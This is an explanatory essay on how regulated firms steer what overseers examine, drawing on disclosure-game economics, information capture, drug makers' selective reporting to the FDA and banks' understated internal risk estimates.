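# How regulated firms shape what their overseers choose to scrutinise

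## How a firm can influence where its overseer looks

Steering is a firm's influence on what its overseer examines. An overseer is anyone whose job is to check a firm, such as a medicines agency, a bank supervisor, an auditor, a researcher with access to a platform's data, or an outside evaluator who tests an AI company's models. Overseers can't examine everything a firm does, so they have to choose what to look at, often using information the firm supplied.

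The shortage is mainly of attention. Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, called the attention of managers "the critical scarce resource" and complained that information systems seldom conserved it. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) applies the point to American regulators. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued an estimated 334 rules a year between 1986 and 1990, most of them technical and obscure. Outsiders do little to make up for what the agency misses. Wagner describes a search of twenty years of major newspapers that found mentions of only about 15 percent of ninety EPA standards for toxic air emissions.

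An overseer decides what to examine, how to judge what it finds, and what to order in response. For example, a factory inspector with one day on site might visit the boiler room instead of the waste store, judge whether the boilers break the rules, and then decide on a fine or a warning. Steering influences the first of these decisions. A mistake there is hard to correct later, because judging the boilers carefully will not reveal drums leaking in the waste store, and the inspector has no reason to suspect that the drums exist.

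A firm can steer where an inspector looks even when the inspector is honest, the rule is strict and the agency distrusts the firm. This makes steering different from bribery, lobbying and regulatory capture. A manager who pays the inspector to ignore the drums is influencing a judgment about something the inspector has already seen. A firm that lobbies for weaker rules wants the leak to become legal. In regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public, which older accounts explained by campaign contributions and the promise of jobs.

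The categories overlap, since a firm can lobby for a law about what gets scrutinised. According to Wagner, the tobacco lobby designed the Data Access Act, which Congress passed in 1998. The Act lets anyone obtain the data behind a federally funded study on which a regulation rests, but it does not cover private research, most of which comes from regulated firms. The Act did not lower any health standard, but it opened publicly funded research to hostile re-examination.

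### The routes

In 1978 Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam published *The Regulation Game*, a book of advice for regulated companies. They called control over the flow of information to an agency "a crucial element in affecting decisions". Wagner quotes their tactics, which include giving the agency only "carefully selected facts" and, when delay would help the company, sending more material than the agency's staff can take in. When the law compels a company to hand over a damaging document, they suggested burying it in irrelevant material, or denying its reliability and starting a new study.

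An imaginary chemical plant is enough to show how these tactics, and some they did not list, affect where an inspector goes.

- **Withholding.** The plant's own test finds solvent in the groundwater and the manager keeps quiet. The inspector spends the visit on the chimneys.
- **Choosing among results.** The plant samples the river at twelve points and sends in the four cleanest readings. Every figure is true, and the inspector crosses the river off the list.
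- **Timing.** The plant reports a spill a week after the inspector has fixed the year's programme of visits.
- **Flooding.** The inspector asks for maintenance records and receives 40,000 unsorted pages, with the record of the cracked valve somewhere among them.
- **Defining the measure.** The plant persuades the inspector to track average emissions over a month. A release that lasts an hour disappears into the average, so nothing in the figures points to the night shift.
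- **Learning the check in advance.** The manager knows that the inspector comes on the first Tuesday in March and runs the dirty process on Wednesday. Visits on random dates would make this harder.
- **Setting conditions of access.** The plant invites a university team to measure its air, provided that the team stays out of the solvent building.

Some of this conduct can be innocent. A plant may need notice of a visit for safety reasons, and maintenance records can be long. If a firm withholds a test, the inspector has no evidence, but if it hands over too much paper, the evidence is in the inspector's own files, and a later inquiry may well blame the inspector for missing it. Firms can also set the agenda earlier by influencing which dangers count as matters for scrutiny, as happens in AI policy.

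### Why silence ought to give a firm away

Two economists gave a reason in 1981 why withholding, which looks like the easiest of these routes, should fail. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether laws that force sellers to disclose add anything to laws against lying. He imagined a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or say something true, but may not lie. If the seller stays silent, a buyer can reason that a seller with, say, three apples would have said "at least three" to get a better price. Silence therefore means an empty box. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

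The argument also applies to a firm and its overseer, and is easier to follow one round at a time. Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, every firm has proof of its own quality, and each wants the overseer to think as well of it as possible.

1. The overseer begins by treating a silent firm as average, at 50. Every firm above 50 does better by showing its proof, so it does.
2. The firms still silent now lie between 0 and 50, and their average is 25. The overseer marks silence down to 25, and every firm between 25 and 50 comes forward.
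3. Silence is now worth 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. In each round the better half of the silent firms leave, until only a firm at zero has nothing to gain by speaking.

Economists call this process unravelling. An overseer in such a world would hardly need powers to compel evidence, because it could treat a firm's silence as a sign that the missing evidence is unfavourable (adverse inference).

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in what he called a persuasion game, which he said could describe a regulated firm and its regulator, among other pairs. The regulator's best strategy is extreme scepticism, and the firm's best reply is full disclosure. Both results depend on strong conditions. In Grossman's example, checking a claim costs nothing, and buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom assumes that the audience can detect any withholding,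 so it can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Milgrom also worked out a version with limited attention, which is closer to an overseer's position. The seller has N pieces of evidence and the buyer can absorb only k of them. Milgrom found an equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour, where the seller always shows the k most favourable pieces. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst piece shown, and discounts them correctly on average. But an inspector who has time for only five of a plant's fifty test reports receives the five most favourable, and can discount the other forty-five correctly on average and still not know which of them shows a leak.

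### When silence is safe

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without damaging the business. Later economists took up the explanation that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has any information to disclose. As Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) explain in *Random Disclosure Costs*, managers cannot prove that they have no information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

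The effect is easy to calculate for the firms above. Quality is still spread evenly from 0 to 100, but a firm now has evidence of its quality only with probability p. A firm without evidence cannot prove that it has none. Let t be the average quality that the overseer expects of a silent firm. A firm with evidence discloses it if its true quality is above t, and otherwise stays silent and lets the overseer assume its quality is t. The overseer's estimate and the firm's threshold for disclosure must therefore be the same number, t.

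Two groups of firms are silent. A share 1 − p of all firms have no evidence, and their average quality is 50. A share p × t/100 have evidence and hide it, and because they lie evenly between 0 and t, their average is t/2. The average over both groups is

t = [50(1 − p) + (p × t/100)(t/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t/100]

which simplifies to

(1 − p)(50 − t) = p t² / 200.

Bertomeu and colleagues' general formula gives the same equation when disclosure costs nothing. The solution is t = 100√(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)). The table shows some values of t and the number of firms that hide evidence.

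| Probability that a firm holds evidence (p) | Threshold (t) | Firms hiding evidence, as a share of all firms | Firms hiding evidence, as a share of silent firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | (only a firm at zero gains nothing by speaking) |

A firm that knows its quality is 10 can stay silent and pass for 41 if half of all firms hold evidence, but for only 24 if nine in ten do. A rule that makes firms produce evidence, such as compulsory testing, therefore reduces what such a firm gains from silence, even if the rule doesn't force firms to hand over the results, as long as the overseer knows that the results probably exist.

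In the third column, the share of firms that hide something is almost the same at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. It is higher in between because more testing also gives more firms a bad result to hide. But the share of silent firms that are hiding something rises from less than a third at p = 0.5 to more than two thirds at p = 0.9, so at the higher value an overseer that has to choose which firms to visit can use silence as a lead.

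Requiring a firm to run a test may still not be enough. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling also fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that it has no more. A plant that submits four clean river samples may have taken forty and withheld the rest, so the overseer also needs to know how many it took.

These thresholds illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for any actual regulator. The example assumes that the overseer draws the right conclusion from silence and that disclosure costs the firm nothing. Costs usually give firms another reason to keep quiet, but Bertomeu and colleagues show that they need not prevent unravelling. Where very bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so bad that firms disclose despite the cost. They also fitted their own model, in which the cost varies between firms and outsiders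 cannot see it, to managers' earnings forecasts. A substantial share of those forecasts carried bad news, which the classical models rule out, so managers evidently volunteer more of it than a simple threshold predicts.

A firm can also disclose evidence later that it first withheld. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended the argument to cases where investors learn bad news on their own. For example, a firm whose quality is 30 stays silent while investors estimate the quality of silent firms at 41. If an outside report then cuts that estimate to 20, the firm gains by showing that its quality is 30, but doing so suggests that it had the evidence all along.

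### Information capture

The overseer in those models lacks evidence, while the one Wagner describes has too much. She uses the term "information capture" to mean gaining control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information participants supply. She developed the term for American rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and then issues a final version.

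An agency has a legal duty to consider every comment it receives, and a firm can file as much as it likes. Staff cannot safely skim these filings, because a court may strike down a rule if the agency answered a significant comment inadequately. Groups that represent the public have to read the same material on much smaller budgets, and some of them give up. The agency is then left with a large volume of technical argument from one side, which can credibly threaten to sue. Appeal courts guard against excessive filings by limiting pages, margins and even font size. Administrative law has almost no such limits, a gap that Wagner calls "filter failure".

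The effect extends to what the agency chooses to examine, as well as to the final rule. Wagner observes that even when several groups take part and argue vigorously, their agenda can control how regulators think about the problem. When only one side takes part, the agency's staff work on the questions that side raised. She proposes, among other things, that courts defer to an agency when a broad range of interests took part in making a rule, and look harder when a single interest dominated.

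Wagner argues that information capture can occur even when the dominant firms are not trying to manipulate the agency and officials are determined to resist. But some participants do intend it. A corporate lawyer told the researcher Cary Coglianese that the aim was to build a persuasive record and "to sort of overwhelm the agency".

The legal scholar Steven Croley considered the theory and found little or no support for it. He argued that if one group gives an agency biased information, an opposing group can rebut it. Wagner answers that the opposing group has often dropped out by then, because the volume of information made it harder to stay involved. Her newspaper search fits that answer, since it shows that few people were watching these rules, but it does not show that the rules came out differently as a result. She writes only that one-sided pressure probably affects at least some of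 the choices in a final rule.

### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that claims of capture are much more common than proof of it. They define capture as a process in which an industry, through its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and to its own benefit. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could refute; show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's; and show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

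A decision that benefits a firm does not meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss call such a benefit "deeply insufficient" as evidence, because a mistake, a coincidence or a good rule with a convenient side effect can also produce it. They trace the weaker standard of evidence to the economist George Stigler, who held that researchers should deduce a regulation's true purpose from its effects. Nearly every regulation helps somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss give the example of the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who noticed that large textile firms stopped pressing for changes to the American cotton dust standards once they had complied. He inferred that the firms valued the standards as a barrier to new competitors. The firms could also have stopped because of inertia, the general difficulty of changing American law, or public support for the rule.

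Colourful documents can also mislead. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' new regulator, because it could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways had captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer expected this to happen.

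They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were removed or completely replaced. The distinction matters because critics have often gone straight from alleging capture to calling for deregulation.

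Wagner's concept of information capture fits awkwardly with this standard, because Carpenter and Moss would not count unintended information capture as capture, however lopsided the result. They accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases, but they prefer that error to finding capture where there is none, which they think is far more common. Unintended information capture matters just as much to an overseer deciding where to look next, because files that nobody has time to read go unexamined whatever the sender's motive.

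Claims of steering need similar care. An inspector who never entered the solvent building may have been short of time, or may have had good reason to think the chimneys were more dangerous. To show that the plant steered the visit, an investigator needs evidence that it did something, such as setting a condition on access, and reason to think the inspector would otherwise have gone in. Showing that the plant did so deliberately also requires evidence of purpose, such as a memo in which the manager explains why the building was off limits.

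## Drug makers: trial results, deaths and rejection letters

American drug regulation is a good place to look for evidence of steering, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knows much more about a drug than the public does. Researchers can compare what a company told the FDA with what it told the public.

A company that wants to sell a new drug must give the FDA the results of all its Phase II and Phase III trials, the later-stage trials that test whether the drug works in patients. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it begins, so a company can't easily hide a failed trial from the agency or replace the outcome it promised to measure with one that came out better. The agency therefore has a nearly complete sampling frame, the list from which an overseer chooses what to check.

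Other people see much less. Doctors and medical journals see the trials that the company publishes. Investors see the company's press releases and, if its shares trade in the United States, the reports it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The FDA posts its own reviews of the trials once it approves a drug. Until then, its regulations have generally barred it from revealing even that the company applied.

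The maker of Acthar, a costly drug for spasms in infants, forwarded to the FDA reports that 20 children who received the drug in 2013 had died. Such reports do not establish that a drug caused a death. But the company did not mention the reports as a risk in its SEC filings, according to Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*. Shareholders therefore had no reason to ask about them.

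### Antidepressant trials in FDA files and in journals

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) measured how far the published record differs from the FDA's. It compared four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013 with twelve older ones that some of the same researchers examined in 2008.

They used the FDA's reviews to list every trial that compared one of the drugs with a placebo as a short-term treatment for major depression. For each trial, they noted whether the FDA judged it positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat the placebo on the trial's main outcome, and then searched for a matching journal article. A trial counted as transparently reported if the article's conclusion matched the FDA's verdict. It did not count if there was no article, or if the article made a negative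 trial look positive by leading with a more favourable result.

| | Twelve older drugs | Four newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Negative trials reported transparently | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in FDA reviews | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Inflation | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Companies reported nearly all positive trials transparently in both periods, so the improvement came from more transparent reporting of negative trials. A doctor who relied on journals would have overestimated the older drugs' effect size by about a third and the newer drugs' by about a fifth. Effect size is a drug's average advantage over placebo divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ from one another.

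Six of the eight newer trials that failed the test never appeared in a journal. The other two, trials of desvenlafaxine in Europe and the United States, had each failed on their main outcome. They were published only in a single article that combined their results and used a different statistical method to handle patients who had dropped out. The abstract featured the combined result, which was statistically significant, while the nonsignificant separate results began on the fifth page of the results section. Turner and colleagues combined the two trials again using the FDA's original figures and found an effect of 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Without the change of method, pooling the trials would not have produced a significant result.

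The halving of the inflation is less certain than the rise in transparent reporting. Turner and colleagues could not formally test whether the inflation had changed, because the FDA and journal figures come from the same trials. The result also depends on which doses they count. When they included only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the inflation for the newer drugs disappeared, with the FDA and journal figures both at 0.33. But the FDA approves the doses that did well, so this version leaves out many results a company would have had reason to hide.

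All eight failures also involved trials of two drugs, desvenlafaxine and vilazodone. For the other two, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, which the FDA approved in 2013, all five negative trials were published as negative. A company tends to use one publication strategy for all its trials of a drug, so the 15 negative trials count as fewer than 15 independent tests of how the industry behaves.

### How much did registration do?

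Between the older drugs and the newer ones, outsiders gained their own list of trials. In 2000 the American government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73 percent in five months of 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for the registry to include basic results.

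A registry entry shows that a trial took place, though it does not oblige anyone to write an article about it. If no article follows, readers know that one is missing and can treat its absence as a bad sign. The unravelling argument depends on their being able to do this.

Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to conclude that the new rules played a major part in the improvement. They add that antidepressants had also attracted lawsuits and much critical research, including their own, and that substantial improvement might have come without the rules.

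Their list of the newer trials allows a rough check of whether registration worked. Eight of the 15 negative trials have a registry number, and companies reported six of those eight transparently. They reported only one of the other seven transparently, and those seven include all six trials that never reached a journal. This pattern is consistent with registration having worked, but five of the six unpublished trials tested vilazodone, so one drug's history could account for most of it. Registered trials also tend to be more recent, so the change in attitudes over time may also have contributed.

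Compliance was poor even after the law took effect. Turner and colleagues report more than $5 billion in accrued fines that the government had not collected, and many journals kept publishing trials that had not been registered in time. They favour having journals decide whether to publish a trial based on its question and methods, before anyone knows the result. More than 300 journals offer this, but few major medical journals do.

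### What companies say when the FDA turns them down

The FDA can turn down an application at two points. Within 60 days of receiving it, the agency checks whether it is complete enough to review and, if not, sends a refuse-to-file letter giving its reasons. If the agency reviews the application in full and decides not to approve it, it sends a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies and often suggests how to fix them. For years the FDA kept both kinds of letter confidential, while the company could publish as much or as little of them as it liked.

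Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues had access to refuse-to-file letters because they worked at the FDA. For *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021), they searched press releases and SEC filings for any mention of all 103 letters that the agency's drug centre had sent between 2008 and 2017 in response to certain kinds of application. Companies had disclosed the existence of 16 letters, or 16 percent, and published none in full. The letters gave 644 reasons for refusal, most of them scientific and 196 of them about safety or efficacy. Companies disclosed 35 of these reasons, or 5 percent, even though the researchers counted a partial or general mention as disclosure.

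Refusals are easier to hide because they are rare. The 103 letters concerned 98 of 2,475 applications, so an outsider who heard nothing about an application and assumed that the FDA had not refused it would be right about 97 times in 100. Silence is therefore hardly evidence of anything, and a company that hides a refusal looks like the many companies whose applications were not refused.

Companies with American shareholders disclosed 14 of their 42 letters, while private companies disclosed one of 35, and the company that disclosed it was preparing to sell shares to the public. This suggests that the duty to inform investors has some effect, although companies with American shareholders still kept quiet about two thirds of their letters. The FDA later posted 29 letters itself, with parts blacked out, after approving the drugs concerned. The median delay between sending a letter and posting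 it was 34 months.

Companies find it harder to keep complete response letters quiet, because investors are usually waiting for the decision. They mostly admitted the refusal but were selective about the reasons. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015) divided 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013 into 687 statements and looked for each one in the company's press release.

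- The press releases matched 93 of the 687 statements, or 14 percent.
- For 11 letters the company issued no press release, and for another 13 the release matched nothing in the letter.
- Of 32 letters that called for a new trial of safety or efficacy, 19 had a press release with a matching statement.
- Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who had received the drug. One company's press release mentioned this.

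*Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015), a post by two lawyers on a blog about FDA law, called these statistics largely uninformative. The study did not establish how many of the 687 statements were material, meaning important enough to matter to an investor, or how many of the companies had to report to the SEC. FDA employees wrote the study, and the agency had wanted to publish the letters for years. Karst and Torrente suspected that the agency was frustrated at having to keep quiet while companies blamed it for arbitrary decisions, and they thought the study might be a "directed advocacy piece".

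Their objection weakens the 14 percent figure, because the letters contained about eleven statements each and nobody would expect a press release to cover them all. It applies less to the narrower counts. A new clinical trial can delay a company by years, yet companies did not report 13 of the 32 demands for one. The deaths are even harder to dismiss as immaterial, though seven letters are a small sample and a difference in death rates can arise by chance.

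### The FDA starts publishing the letters

An FDA task force proposed in 2010 that the agency publish both kinds of letter when it sent them. Companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information, and the FDA did not act. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, also considered the idea and dropped it. Josh Morrison, who runs the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, quotes him in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* as saying the issue "was never industry objections; it was FDA resources", because removing trade secrets from the letters would take so much staff time.

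In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, though the professional society RAPS pointed out that a determined reader could already find them among the agency's documents on each drug. The larger change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them.

On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition against the policy on behalf of an unnamed drug company. According to *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026), Covington argued that the FDA's own regulations bar the agency from disclosing that an unapproved application exists unless the company has acknowledged it. Covington counted 127 published letters about unapproved applications, at least 36 of which were the first public sign of the application. It also argued that the releases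 broke trade secret laws, and that the FDA had reversed a decades-old position without properly explaining why or considering the companies that had relied on it.

The company's practical complaint was that publishing rejection letters would help its competitors. A letter may explain what was wrong with a trial's design or with the outcome it measured, which the applicant may have spent many months and a great deal of money finding out. The FDA sees helping other developers as a benefit, and argued in a bulletin that publication would let them avoid common mistakes, give patients and doctors more insight into treatments, and make companies give investors complete information.

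Companies also complained that the letters give only the FDA's side. Capricor Therapeutics, whose cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease the FDA had rejected, said the agency published the rejection letter without warning and had misinterpreted the company's efficacy data, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026).

The petition called the releases unlawful, but its main request was only that the FDA notify a company before publishing its letter and allow ten days for objections, as BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters* reported. If the FDA published the letter anyway, it would have to explain why in writing. The agency already follows a similar procedure when a member of the public requests documents that may be confidential. A company knows better than the FDA which details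 are trade secrets, so advance notice would probably prevent some mistaken disclosures. It would also let the company argue for removing passages that were merely embarrassing.

The FDA stopped posting new letters that April. The health department confirmed the pause to Fierce Biotech only in July, a few days before the FDA posted 14 more letters on the 10th. A spokesperson then told Fierce Biotech that publication would continue and that the FDA had used the pause to improve how it reviewed and redacted the letters. By then the FDA had proposed a rule to strengthen its authority to publish them. Before leaving in May, Marty Makary, the commissioner who introduced the policy, had also asked Congress to change the law.

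On 2 October, FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) still argued for openness. Morrison notes that the agency cited the 14 percent figure as evidence that selective disclosure "risks misleading patients and investors alike". On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported what looked like a second pause.

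Publication may already have changed what companies say. The law firm Debevoise warned in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) that shareholders and enforcement agencies could now compare a company's statement with the letter itself and cite any discrepancy in a lawsuit. Analysts told BioSpace for *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* that companies had become more forthcoming about rejections since July 2025, but the article includes no count to support their impression. Repeating the 2015 comparison on press releases from before and after the change would provide one.

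### Choosing the analysis and the date

In the examples so far, the FDA has been the party with full information. But a company that must submit its results still chooses how to analyse them and, within limits, when to send them. Both choices affect what the FDA notices.

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, is the best documented example. Merck tested the drug in people with Alzheimer's disease or milder cognitive impairment to see if it could prevent or slow dementia. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, used internal documents that emerged in lawsuits over the drug to reconstruct how the company reported the deaths in these trials.

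The dispute is about two ways of counting deaths. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every death in the group the patient was assigned to, whether or not the patient kept taking the drug. An on-treatment analysis counts deaths only while patients are taking the drug, or shortly afterwards. If a patient on the drug falls ill, stops taking it and dies two months later, the first method counts that death against the drug, but the second may leave it out. An on-treatment analysis can be defensible, since a death long after the last pill may have nothing to do with the drug, but it will miss harm that makes patients stop treatment and kills them later.

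In April 2001 Merck's own intention-to-treat analysis found 34 deaths among patients on rofecoxib and 12 among those on placebo, in groups of about the same size. In July the company sent the FDA a safety update that omitted this analysis and used the on-treatment method, which in Psaty and Kronmal's view minimised the appearance of a risk. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Merck about the findings, noting that the FDA did not receive the full analysis until 2003 (Senate Finance Committee, 2008). Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 because of its risks to the heart.

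Merck called the accusation "just plain wrong" and said that it had given the FDA complete mortality data from the Alzheimer's studies, according to Fierce Biotech's *Merck Responds to Journal of the American Medical Association Articles*. *Maker of Vioxx Is Accused of Deception*, a newspaper report reproduced by the law firm Terrell Hogan, quotes James Fitzpatrick, a lawyer for Merck. He said that the company had told the FDA in 2001 that it was still collecting data. He also said that the difference in deaths was already "quite clear if you looked at the on-drug data", and argued that adding deaths after patients stopped the drug would have changed nothing. Psaty replied that the deaths were a large safety signal, and that fewer patients would have used the drug if Merck had made the signal public promptly.

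Merck's general statement does not contradict the chronology, because a company can supply complete data two years late. Fitzpatrick's argument is better, since it implies that the FDA had enough information in July 2001 to see the problem. But if the April analysis added nothing, Merck would have lost little by sending it. The documents are strong evidence that Merck had a less favourable analysis and sent a more favourable one, but weaker evidence of its motives and of what the FDA would otherwise have done. One of the paper's two authors had worked for a plaintiff's lawyer, though the figures come from Merck's files.

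The delay became known only because patients and their families sued. An agency that receives one analysis has no particular reason to suspect a second exists. Requiring the company to submit every analysis of deaths it has run, or specifying the method in advance, would address this problem more directly than requiring it to submit the trial.

Once a drug is on sale, the FDA depends on reports of adverse events, which are bad outcomes after someone takes a medicine, whether or not it caused them. These reports are often what leads the agency to re-examine a drug and consider a new warning, restriction or ban. Most come through the manufacturer, which must report any serious and unexpected event within 15 days of learning about it.

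Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic examined more than 1.6 million such reports from 2004 to 2014. According to Andrews, they found that about 10 percent, or some 160,000, arrived late, and that reports of deaths were late more often than the rest.

| Time taken to reach the FDA | Reports without a death | Reports of a death |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 90 days | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| More than 90 days | 4% | almost 6% |

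About 12 percent of the reports of deaths were late, compared with 9 percent of the others. The gap is modest, but one would expect companies to report deaths more promptly.

Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Some Adverse Events Not Reported in Regulated Time Frame To FDA*, suggested that manufacturers may have an innocent reason for delay, since they may want to investigate and verify an event before reporting it, especially a death. The rules do not require this. A company can send the first report within 15 days and add what it learns later, and the researchers saw no plausible practical reason for delays of several months. But their data cannot distinguish companies that were verifying a death from those that were withholding the report.

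The delays may be worse than these figures show, because the manufacturer itself records when it received a report and decides whether the event was serious enough for the deadline to apply. In warning letters, the FDA has accused companies of getting both wrong in their own favour. But Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published the study, said that companies had faced no disciplinary action for missing the deadline, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*.

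Ma and his colleagues proposed higher penalties and, more simply, encouraging patients and doctors to report directly to the FDA. Only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports went directly to the agency in 2013. The FDA would have to sort through more raw reports, including duplicates and mistakes, but the manufacturer would no longer decide when the agency heard about a death.

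## Banks: risk estimates that supervisors could not easily check

Banks give their supervisors predictions, such as the chance that a borrower will fail to repay, whereas drug companies report to the FDA on completed trials. International rules let large banks use such predictions to calculate how much capital they need, but a supervisor may need years of data to find out that a prediction was too optimistic.

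Capital here means shareholders' money, as opposed to deposits and other borrowing. Losses reduce it first, so a bank with more capital can survive more bad loans. Banks tend to hold less than would be best for the public, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue shift part of the cost of a failure onto others. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, therefore agrees on minimum requirements, which each country writes into its own law. For a loan, the basic calculation is

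capital required = size of loan × risk weight × 8%.

The committee's first agreement, in 1988, gave ordinary company loans a fixed risk weight of 100 percent. A loan to a struggling company needed no more capital than a loan to a sound one but earned more interest, so the rule encouraged banks to take risks. The second agreement, Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let large banks calculate risk weights with their own models. The most important input is the borrower's probability of default within a year. Supervisors approve each model, but the bank designs it and supplies the data.

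Suppose a bank lends a company 100 million. At a risk weight of 50 percent the loan needs 4.0 million of capital, and at 40 percent it needs 3.2 million. The 0.8 million saved is enough to support another 25 million of similar loans. The lower estimate also makes the loan look safer and the bank look better capitalised, so a supervisor who can open only a few files has reason to examine other loans and other banks first.

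Checking the estimates is slow work. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) point out in *The limits of model-based regulation* that many banks have more than 100 risk models, with thousands of parameters. Defaults are also rare. If a bank reports a default probability of 0.4 percent for each of 1,000 companies and the true figure is 0.55 percent, the supervisor expects four defaults in a year and will typically see five or six. But if the bank's estimate were right and defaults were independent, six or more would occur in about one year in five. In practice defaults cluster in recessions, which makes a single bad year even weaker evidence against the model.

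### German loans under two sets of rules

Behn and his colleagues tested the estimates using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, from 2008 to 2012. Forty-five banks had chosen to use their own models, but the supervisor had to approve the models for each loan portfolio separately, and switching could take five years. Meanwhile, each bank estimated default probabilities for all these loans, but the estimates determined capital requirements only for the portfolios that had moved to the new system.

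| Loans by the 45 banks | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate determined capital |
|---|---|---|
| Number of yearly loan observations | 59,000 | 237,985 |
| Average estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Share that actually defaulted | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The banks' risk estimates were slightly too high when they had no effect on capital, but about a third too low when they did.

The two columns contain different companies, so the main comparison uses companies that borrowed from at least two of the banks at once, with one loan in each system. For the same company in the same year, estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not. Both banks were predicting the same event, because loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. At the median estimate, correcting an error of this size would raise the capital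 requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

The errors were largest where they saved the most capital. Under the Basel formula, required capital rises steeply with default probability among the safest borrowers and more slowly among risky ones. For the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted a default rate of 0.06 percent, but the actual rate was 0.53 percent. The formula therefore required €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending, when the actual default rate would have required €6.10. Across all the loans under the new system, Behn and colleagues estimated the shortfall at €34.7 billion, or 76 percent of the capital the banks had to hold against the unsecured part. Most of it came from the loans that looked safest, which a supervisor would have had least reason to examine.

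Banks underestimated risk more on loans made in the year after the 2007 reform than on those made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. They did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system, where supervisors could easily have spotted a cut. Loan officers may have left unfavourable impressions of a company's managers or prospects out of the model's inputs. The supervisor had approved the model but could not easily see such omissions.

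### Several banks, one borrower

American supervisors can compare banks' risk estimates directly, because large companies often borrow from several banks through a single syndicated loan. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than other banks in the same syndicate. The 2014 draft, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, covers 15 banks and 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013.

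One bank's estimates of default probability averaged 25 percent below the group's median for the same loans, while another's averaged 69 percent above. A capital ratio one percentage point lower went with an estimated default probability 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the median estimate of 0.7 percent. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in estimates between banks with little capital and those with plenty reached one percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

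The link to capital was stronger for loans that made up a large part of a bank's portfolio, where a lower risk estimate saves more capital. It was also stronger for loans to privately held companies, which publish less information and so leave the bank more room for judgment.

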